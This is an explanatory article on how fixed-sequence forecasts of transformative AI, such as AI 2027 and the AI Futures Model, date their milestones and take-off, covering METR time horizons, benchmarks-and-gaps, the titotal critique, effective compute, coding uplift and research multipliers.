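# The reliability of fixed-sequence timeline forecasts for transformative AI

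## What is a fixed-sequence forecast of transformative AI?

A fixed-sequence forecast of transformative AI is a forecast in which AI reaches milestones in a set order and the date of each milestone depends partly on the date of the one before. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a dated story about a fictional AI company. In the story, AI takes over the company's programming in March 2027, then its research, and by December it is far better than people at every mental task.

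Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, though some researchers define it differently. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) defined it as AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work, and noted that the field had no agreed threshold. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI that can do almost everything. High-level machine intelligence, a term common in surveys of AI researchers, means that unaided machines can do every task better than people.

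The forecast date depends heavily on the definition used. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation. Much of this gap seems to come from wording alone, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey in which two such questions, written to be logically equivalent, had median answers of 45 and 120 years.

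In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Take-off is the period after that, from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. A "fast" take-off lasts months or about a year rather than decades. People often argue about timelines without saying which milestone they mean, as the AI commentator Zvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

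### The ladder in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland, another author, has a strong record in forecasting competitions, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started over, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings: the race between developers continues in one and slows in the other. The team said they were aiming for predictive accuracy rather than advocacy.

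The story depends on four milestones defined in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). The dates below come from the ending in which the race continues. The last column shows what became of each milestone in the AI Futures Model, which replaced the same group's earlier forecasting models in December 2025.

| Milestone in AI 2027 | Short definition | Date in the story | Counterpart in the AI Futures Model |
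|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | Automated coder: can replace a company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | August 2027 | Same name, lower bar: matches the best researchers, with no extra speed or numbers |
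| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 | Same name, similar definition |
| (no counterpart) | | | Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI: at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | Same name, for virtually all cognitive tasks |

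The full definitions are stricter than the short ones. A company has a superhuman coder once it could use 5% of its computing power to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's top coder. "Coding" includes building and running experiments but not choosing which ones to run. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same requirements for speed and numbers across all of AI research.

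Kokotajlo and Lifland define the two superintelligent milestones using the gap in skill between the median professional and the best one. To qualify, an AI must exceed the best professional by twice that gap on a logarithmic scale. For example, if the best researcher at a company had four times the skill of the median researcher, a superintelligent AI researcher would need sixteen times the skill of the best.

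The later model dropped the thirtyfold requirements and separated coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) counts the automated coder as achieved when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test for the superhuman AI researcher is now whether a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. These definitions are less demanding than those of April 2025, so a date for the automated coder is not directly comparable with a date for the superhuman coder, though the two milestones are close.

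The idea behind the ladder goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks would set off an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is itself an intellectual task, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a still better one. In AI 2027, AI only has to become good at AI research to start the process. The research then goes faster, and AI's other abilities grow as a result.

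### Order, first date and gaps

A fixed-sequence forecast combines claims about the order of the milestones, the date of the first, and the time between them. Any of these claims can be right while another is wrong.

The AI 2027 team used separate papers to estimate the first date and the gaps between milestones. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed it would arrive in March 2027 and estimated how long the remaining milestones would take. If the coder arrives in 2030 instead, the first date was wrong, but the estimate of the gaps is still untested. That estimate could be badly wrong even if the date is right, for example if the coder arrives in March 2027 and ten slow years follow.

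Part of the order is true by definition, which makes it a less risky claim than it looks. Coding is a component of AI research, so a superhuman coder cannot come after a superhuman AI researcher, though the two could arrive together. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher or very close to one. Other parts of the order are predictions. The definitions allow an AI to match top experts at nearly every job before it becomes vastly better than people at AI research, or the other way round.

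In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the story. At that pace, they calculated, the take-off would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening entirely within 2027. Their calculation keeps the order of events but delays the start and lengthens the gaps, so the forecast's claim about order can hold even if its claims about timing fail. Kokotajlo had similarly written in December 2025 that he still expected basically the same sequence of events, perhaps a year or two slower.

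The claims are logically separate but can still be correlated. In the AI Futures Project model, simulations in which the coder arrives early also tend to have a fast take-off, because some of the same assumptions drive both. Kokotajlo was not sure that this is correct. He reasoned that if the coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated so much computing power by then that take-off could be extremely fast. So even if a forecast gets the coder's arrival date right, what that date implies about the speed of take-off is disputed.

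### Scenario, most likely year, median and distribution

A scenario is a single concrete story. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, so a scenario can be a forecaster's best guess and still be improbable. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this and describe their work as "depicting one of many possible futures".

Forecasters also summarize their views with single dates, including the modal year and the median, which are easy to confuse. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) defines the modal year as the year in which a milestone is most likely to arrive, and the median as the time by which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived. For AI milestones the median usually falls later, because a milestone that has not been reached cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed without limit, which gives the probability distribution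 a long tail of later years.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 48% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median falls in 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

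AI 2027 took its title from its authors' most likely year, though the launch post, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The authors' medians for the superhuman coder were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland. Lifland and Jurkovic gave Lifland's forecast an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050, and three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch had a joint median of 2033. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when drafting began in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication.

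The gaps between milestones in the story were also somewhat shorter than the central estimate in its take-off supplement. If a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the supplement's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, four months later than in the story, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to past 2100. That estimate assumed no growth in the computing power used for training.

When the group published its new model, several newspapers confused the two kinds of date. They compared the old most likely year with the new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The change between medians was smaller but still large. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and in January 2026 it was December 2030. AI Futures Project called the newspapers' comparison wrong, but conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.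 AI 2027 included caveats in its text, but a title with a year in it reaches more people than a caveat. In November 2025, AI 2027 gained a note in its foreword explaining the distinction.

A full distribution avoids most of this trouble. In December 2025 Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Those three numbers show that he took an early date seriously but was very unsure, which a single year can't show. A date with no probability attached is the least informative. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* raises this problem about the AI company Anthropic, because some of its statements suggest a probability above 50% while others read differently.

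A forecast's conditions matter as much as its probabilities. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no major disruption of supply chains. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) admitted that the group had not been clear about whether it was forecasting what would happen or what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. Its forecasts now assume the latter.

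The newest forecast, from November 2026, has a similar condition. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Zvi puts the chance a little below 50%. If governments imposed a long pause, the condition would fail and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

### Four senses of "reliable"

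In the simplest sense, a forecast is reliable if its milestones arrive close to the predicted dates. Even this is hard to check, because the forecasts are about what a leading company has built internally, and outsiders may learn of it late or have to rely on the company's word.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in five of the events given a 20% chance should happen. If a forecaster gave a 20% chance to a superhuman coder appearing in 2027 and none appears, that does not show the forecast was wrong. Only a long record of such forecasts would show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

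A forecast is robust if its results survive reasonable changes of assumption. The early record is poor. A month after AI 2027 came out, Lifland revised his two models in response to feedback, and the median date for the superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in one and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. In August 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues found that three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. The methods were based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. They found this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

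Finally, a forecast can be reliable as a guide to decisions, though a forecast that is reliable in the other senses is not always reliable in this one, or the reverse. A distribution that runs from next year to the end of the century may be perfectly calibrated and still leave a government unsure what to do first. A story with the wrong date may also prompt preparations that turn out to be needed. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their work to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are valuable whether or not the war happens. For decisions, the early tail of the distribution can matter more than its middle. Zvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would leave, and equally bad if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

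## How is the date of the first milestone estimated?

Forecasters date the first milestone by choosing a measurable quantity, deciding what level it has to reach, and projecting when it will get there. Measuring today's level is usually the easier part. Nobody has yet seen an automated coder, so forecasters have to use their judgment to set the required level and the shape of the curve leading up to it.

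### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report that estimated when transformative AI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed to train it with what a developer could afford. No existing AI was close enough to serve as a guide to how much computing power was needed, so she based her estimate of that amount on biology.

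Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, about 10^24 operations, based on roughly 10^15 operations a second over the billion or so seconds in the first thirty years of life. Her highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. Three more anchors assumed a neural network comparable to the brain, trained by the methods of the time, and differed in how long the network had to act before its trainers could tell whether it had done well. The last based the network's size on the human genome. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution for the computation required.

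She then projected what developers could afford as chips get cheaper, companies spend more, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. For any year, the chance that transformative AI is affordable is the share of the distribution below the largest training run somebody could pay for. Her median date was around 2050.

The anchors are up to seventeen orders of magnitude apart, so the date depends heavily on the weights. In 2020 there was little evidence from AI itself for choosing those weights. The method also had no earlier milestone, such as an automated coder, that could show whether the forecast was on track. Later forecasters still compared required and available computing power, but they estimated the requirement from measurements of what AI can do.

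### Extending the time horizon

The most influential of these measurements is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its researchers give software tasks to both people and AI models and record how long skilled people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes in half of its attempts. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program by using graphics chips, takes a specialist about eight hours. METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, perhaps faster recently.

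For AI 2027, Lifland and Jurkovic extended this trend to the superhuman coder. They started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, METR's measurement for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, between the seven months seen since 2019 and the roughly 3.5 months seen since 2024, which was based on few models. They added about four months for making the AI thirty times faster and cheaper than people, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they sell. They also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

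The two forecasters disagreed most about the required horizon. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was ten years. Lifland first estimated that an AI would need a horizon of six months on real work, measured by how long the best people would take. He then raised the figure to ten years because METR's tasks leave out some difficulties of real work and METR timed competent people rather than the best ones. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

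If the doubling time stays constant, the core of the calculation is one line:

**waiting time = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ present horizon)**

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. In May 2026 the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours. Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours. Kokotajlo adopted this requirement in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 quarterly update, lowering it from three years. The horizon then has to grow about 645-fold, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would take about 37 months, until mid-2029. At seven months per doubling, it would take about 65 months, until late 2031.

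The doublings may also get faster. If the first takes time *d* and each later one takes 10% less than the one before, then *n* doublings take *d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1. If the first doubling takes four months, the wait for a one-year horizon falls to about 25 months, which would end in mid-2028.

The table repeats the calculation for other requirements as an illustration. Unlike the authors' model, it leaves out AI's help with research, the cost adjustment and all uncertainty about the inputs.

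| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3.1 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each | Wait if the first takes 4 months and each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (160 hours) | 5.7 | 23 months | 40 months | 18 months |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | 37 months | 65 months | 25 months |
| 10 work-years | 12.7 | 51 months | 89 months | 29 months |
| 1,200 work-years | 19.6 | 78 months | 137 months | 35 months |

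With a constant doubling time, a tenfold error in the required horizon changes the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it applies to every doubling still to come. The values in the last column barely change with the required horizon.

AI 2027's date was early largely because of assumptions beyond METR's trend. With Lifland's medians of 15 minutes, ten years and 4.5 months, the same formula puts the milestone about 73 months after March 2025, in spring 2031, if the doubling time stays constant. His simulation gave a median of August 2027. Most of the difference came from doubling times that shorten and from AI's help with research.

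### What the time horizon does not measure

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result, while much real programming has neither. The human times also depend on whom METR timed. Lifland and Jurkovic note that people who were new to METR's own code took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues in it than employees who already knew it. An AI's horizon would look shorter if METR measured it by those employees' times.

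The people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes on this measure, because humans also succeed less often on longer tasks. Jurkovic saw this as a reason to think that an AI with a fairly short horizon might outdo people at many coding tasks. It also makes it hard to say what horizon an AI would need to match a company's whole coding staff.

The choice of tasks can move the estimated date by more than a year, even if forecasters agree on the trend. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. If the horizon doubles every four months, a factor of 20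 shifts the date by about 17 months, and a factor of two or three shifts it by four to six months.

METR has also changed its set of tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an update called Time Horizon 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and the estimated growth rose from about 3.3 times a year to about 10 times, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. If so, today's doubling time would be too short for a forecast that runs to 2029 or beyond. AI Futures Project nevertheless moved towards the faster rate in April 2026, when it cut its doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

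### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to another method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will master a particular benchmark, then adds time for each part of the job that the benchmark leaves out.

The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks such as making model-training code run faster. Scores are continuous. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, while the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the highest score. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assuming that scores would level off at around 2.0, and estimated that AI would reach 1.5 in 2026.

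An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do the job of a company's engineers. The forecasters therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Each step keeps the earlier requirements and adds a harder one.

| What the AI must newly manage | Lifland's median (months) | Jurkovic's median (months) | FutureSearch's median (months) |
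|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, with no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The exact projects of AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Thirty times the speed, with thirty times as many agents as engineers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
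| Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums only show the rough scale. The simulation drew each gap from a wide range, then shortened the total to account for AI speeding up research along the way. Lifland's median assumption was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times faster, with the speed-up building gradually as the gaps closed.

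The professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the same method and reached much later dates. Their joint median was January 2032 within the model and November 2033 after they allowed for factors outside it. They were slightly more optimistic than the other two about month-long projects, the step most closely tied to METR's trend, but they expected far more difficulty with large codebases, missing feedback and problems nobody had listed.

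One of the forecasters' reasons was that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked theirs 3.4 times, so the agents might do much worse on work that has no score to check. The forecasters also expected that real projects would require an AI to follow the changing and often unstated wishes of dozens of people. A third reason was that training an AI to work on very large codebases might need artificial training data that is hard to make.

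Six months later, FutureSearch (2025) described its forecast as about three times longer than those of its co-authors. That ratio is roughly right for Jurkovic, whose overall median was 2028, but too high for Lifland, whose median was 2030. The method alone does little to determine the date, since three sets of forecasters used the same list of gaps and still differed by years, mainly over the items with the least data.

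The calculation also contained a bug, which the forecasters reported in December 2025. It made the research speed-up from AI grow too quickly at first. In their example, AI makes AI research 1.1 times faster at the start and 8.5 times faster at the end. Halfway there, research should have been 1.87 times faster, but the code made it 3.06 times faster. The bug had made the model's median about nine months too early.

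### The dispute over the curve

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of both methods. It mainly criticized the assumption that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland had given this pattern a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the later ones take 4.05 months, then about 3.6, and so on. The total can never exceed 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, and the curve crosses every possible requirement before then. This is true for any starting horizon, even a nanosecond. The last column of the first table has the same property, so raising the requirement 15,000-fold, from one work-month to 1,200 work-years, adds only 17 months.

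A reader of AI 2027 had already tried an extreme version in the published code, replacing the starting horizon of 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035 because more than half of the simulations did not use the shortening curve. That curve therefore largely determined the most likely date, regardless of the starting data.

Lifland objected to the test itself, arguing that the chance that doublings get shorter should depend on the starting horizon, so anyone who greatly lowers the horizon should also lower that chance. This is a reasonable defence of how he meant the model to be used, but the original code did not adjust the chance automatically.

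The deeper disagreement was over why doubling times should shorten at all. Lifland and Jurkovic reasoned that long tasks have many skills in common. Someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, while going from a one-day project to a two-day one may require more. titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which has far more examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. He also pointed out that, late on the curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks, and asked what could change in that time. Defenders of the curve replied that an AI able to match people generally should match them on tasks of any length, given proportionate time.

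titotal also compared the curves with METR's data. After the research speed-up was included, even the curve labelled "exponential" grew faster than exponentially and matched the record only loosely. The shortening curve fitted worse. A graph published with AI 2027 looked better, but it did not come from the model. It used doublings that shortened by 15% instead of 10%, and it left out METR's two earliest models.

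Even a good fit would have been weak evidence for the forecast, because there were only eleven data points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The estimated date also varied widely with the assumptions. Continuing METR's seven-month trend met Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, the faster recent trend met them in mid-2027 and mid-2029, and a curve that levelled off never met either.

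The benchmarks-and-gaps method had a similar problem. The forecasters had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used their judgments of when the benchmark would be saturated. titotal found that the fit depended on the assumed ceiling. When he estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve levelled off at about the score AI had already reached.

Lifland, replying for Kokotajlo as well, conceded several of these points and paid titotal a $500 bounty. He accepted that the graph did not represent the model, that the "exponential" label was misleading, and that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. He also withdrew one argument that doubling times would shorten. The argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training than before, which made faster growth more likely. titotal showed that this trend pointed the other way, because earlier release makes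 progress look faster than it is.

Lifland rejected the claim that the model's conclusion had failed. He argued that forecasters must estimate important effects even when data are missing, and that a ceiling of about 0.5 on RE-Bench made no sense because METR's own reference solutions scored 1.0. His revised models still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He first wrote that the criticisms would not change his overall median significantly, then amended this to say they plausibly would.

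In May 2025, before the critique, Lifland followed suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson, and made the rate of shortening uncertain and allowed the shortening to begin only at longer horizons. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which moved the time-horizon method's median 13 months later. titotal thought the delayed start was no better justified than the original curve. Lifland answered that the argument for shortening is strongest at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than going from one day to ten. In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

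titotal's case is strong as a criticism of how much the data could support. It gives less reason to expect a late date, because a plain continuation of the faster recent trend also led to the late 2020s. Later evidence has favoured a faster pace, though not necessarily the shortening curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, the models trained to work through a problem before answering. A single new kind of model could have caused one jump to a faster rate. For the shortening curve to be right, the rate has to keep rising.

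### Effective compute and the AI Futures Model

The newer AI Futures Model uses effective compute as its central quantity, rather than extending the time horizon directly over calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used to train an AI with the efficiency of the software. A new algorithm that achieves the same ability with half the computing power doubles the effective compute of a given training run.

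To estimate when the automated coder will arrive, the model first projects growth in computing power and the human research workforce. From these it calculates how quickly software improves, and therefore how quickly effective compute grows. It then uses METR's record to relate effective compute to the time horizon. The forecaster chooses the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts this into a required amount of effective compute. The milestone arrives when the leading company reaches that amount.

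The newer model also includes a feedback loop in which growing effective compute lets AI take over a larger share of coding tasks, which adds to research labour and makes software improve faster. In the AI 2027 methods, forecasters guessed the speed-up at the beginning and end and interpolated between them. The newer model calculates the speed-up from how much of the coding AI can do.

Extending a straight line through past time horizons assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue. A forecast based on effective compute can instead account for changes such as a slowdown in building data centres, which lowers the growth rate and delays the milestone. But forecasters still had to make the two hardest judgments from the earlier method: what horizon was required, and how sharply the horizon would bend upwards as effective compute grew.

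Effective compute is also hard to define. Two training runs have the same effective compute only if they produce equal ability, so the quantity depends on how one measures ability. Lifland and colleagues admitted in August 2026 that treating training compute as one number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught". By default, their website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The model relates this index to effective compute by assuming that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points.

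The August version also corrected a bias towards early dates. The model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace without AI's help. This became less accurate as AI began to contribute, and the model counted some of AI's contribution twice.

### Coding uplift and revenue

Lifland and colleagues no longer rely on the time horizon alone to set the required effective compute, and have added two other methods. They explained in August 2026 that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve.

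They gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they extrapolate the gain, which is uplift minus 1. In the simplest version the gain doubles at a steady rate:

**waiting time = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

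The required level affects the estimated date less here than it did for the time horizon. Requiring an uplift of 32, the full model's central estimate, instead of 20 would add less than four months to the forecast. Lifland and his colleagues also expect this curve to bend upwards less than the time horizon's.

The weakest input to the estimate is the present uplift. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times faster, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected to benefit from AI were less likely to take part. In Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026, the average answer was 4 times. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers are unchanged, the estimated date for an automated coder is autumn 2027 with a present uplift of 4, spring 2029 with 1.2, and spring 2030 with 1.04.

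The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's surveys. The reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and his colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the newest model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. They think staff probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that the growth is real unless the overestimate has also been growing.

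There is good reason to be careful with such surveys. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers. METR was assessing risk rather than a timeline, but the same problems affect survey estimates of uplift. Uplift is closer to the milestone than the time horizon is and easier to interpret, but it is harder to measure, and estimates of it depend much more on what employees believe.

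Revenue is easier to observe than either. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI developer's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. They project this relationship forward and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first developed an automated coder. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's April update suggested the combined income of all software engineers as a yardstick. Revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to AI ability, such as when a company devotes more of its computing power to serving customers. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow soon and assumed a current rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year.

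Each forecaster weights the three methods and then adjusts the combined result for what the model leaves out. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Although all three used the same model, their final medians ranged over more than two years, from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland, with Halstead's at January 2029.

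By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then. They kept only the simulations that matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in those simulations. They also extrapolated several simpler trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, and most of these gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028.

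## How is the speed of the later steps estimated?

No AI has yet taken over a company's AI research, so forecasters have no past trend to extend for the steps after the automated coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland instead asked how long each step in AI 2027 would take human researchers without AI, and how much faster the work would go with it.

To estimate the human time, they imagined a company that has built a superhuman coder but isn't allowed to use it. The company keeps the same researchers and chips, and has to reach the next milestone through better software, which includes algorithms and training data. They then divided this time by a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves because AI helps with the research. They focused on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to manufacture in large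 numbers.

### Turning human years into calendar months

With a constant multiplier of 5, four years of human work would take just under ten months. But AI improves as the work goes on, so the multiplier rises. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it grows exponentially with the share of the work completed, from m₀ at the start of a step to m₁ at the end. Adding up the time for each small piece of work gives the length of the whole step:

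**T = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀)**

H is the time humans would need alone, T is the calendar time and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a step would take humans four years. If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step, it takes about 4.8 months. If the multiplier rises only from 2 to 4, the same step takes about 17 months.

The multiplier at the start of a step affects the step's length more than the multiplier at the end, because the work is slowest at the start. When the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, the first half of the work takes about 69% of the time. Doubling the final multiplier to 50 saves only one month, while halving the initial multiplier to 2.5 adds almost three months.

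The table shows Kokotajlo and Lifland's inputs and the dates from their simulation, which starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027. The fourth column shows the formula's results for their median inputs.

| Step | Human-only time: median (80% interval) | Multiplier at start and end | Time from the formula | Median arrival in the simulation (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
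| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The median estimates for human-only research add up to 118 years, which the multipliers reduce to about ten months. The forecast of a fast take-off therefore depends on very large multipliers, not on the remaining research being easy.

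The professional forecasters from FutureSearch predicted a slower take-off mainly because they assumed less acceleration. Three of them estimated that humans would take 11.5 years to get from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher, well under the 19 years in the table. Yet they expected the step to take about a year of calendar time, roughly three times as long as in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Their medians imply an average speed-up of around 12, compared with around 60.

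### Where the inputs come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long humans would take to complete the first step by considering what a superhuman coder might still lack. If it only needed new training exercises, humans might take about two years to provide them. If the exercises also needed much more computing power, or if the missing skills required a scientific advance, their median estimate was about five years. They thought a scientific obstacle would take years rather than decades to overcome, because AI had passed several similar ones in the previous decade.

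The forecasters estimated that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next, so the forecasters looked for ways a company could use plentiful coding to get more from its chips. The company could switch all its computing power to its most valuable project at any moment, which they thought would make research 1.5 to 3 times faster. It could also run smaller experiments, catch more bugs before they ruined a result, and test more in each experiment. They lowered the estimate slightly because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8, and they settled on 5, which they called "just a guess".

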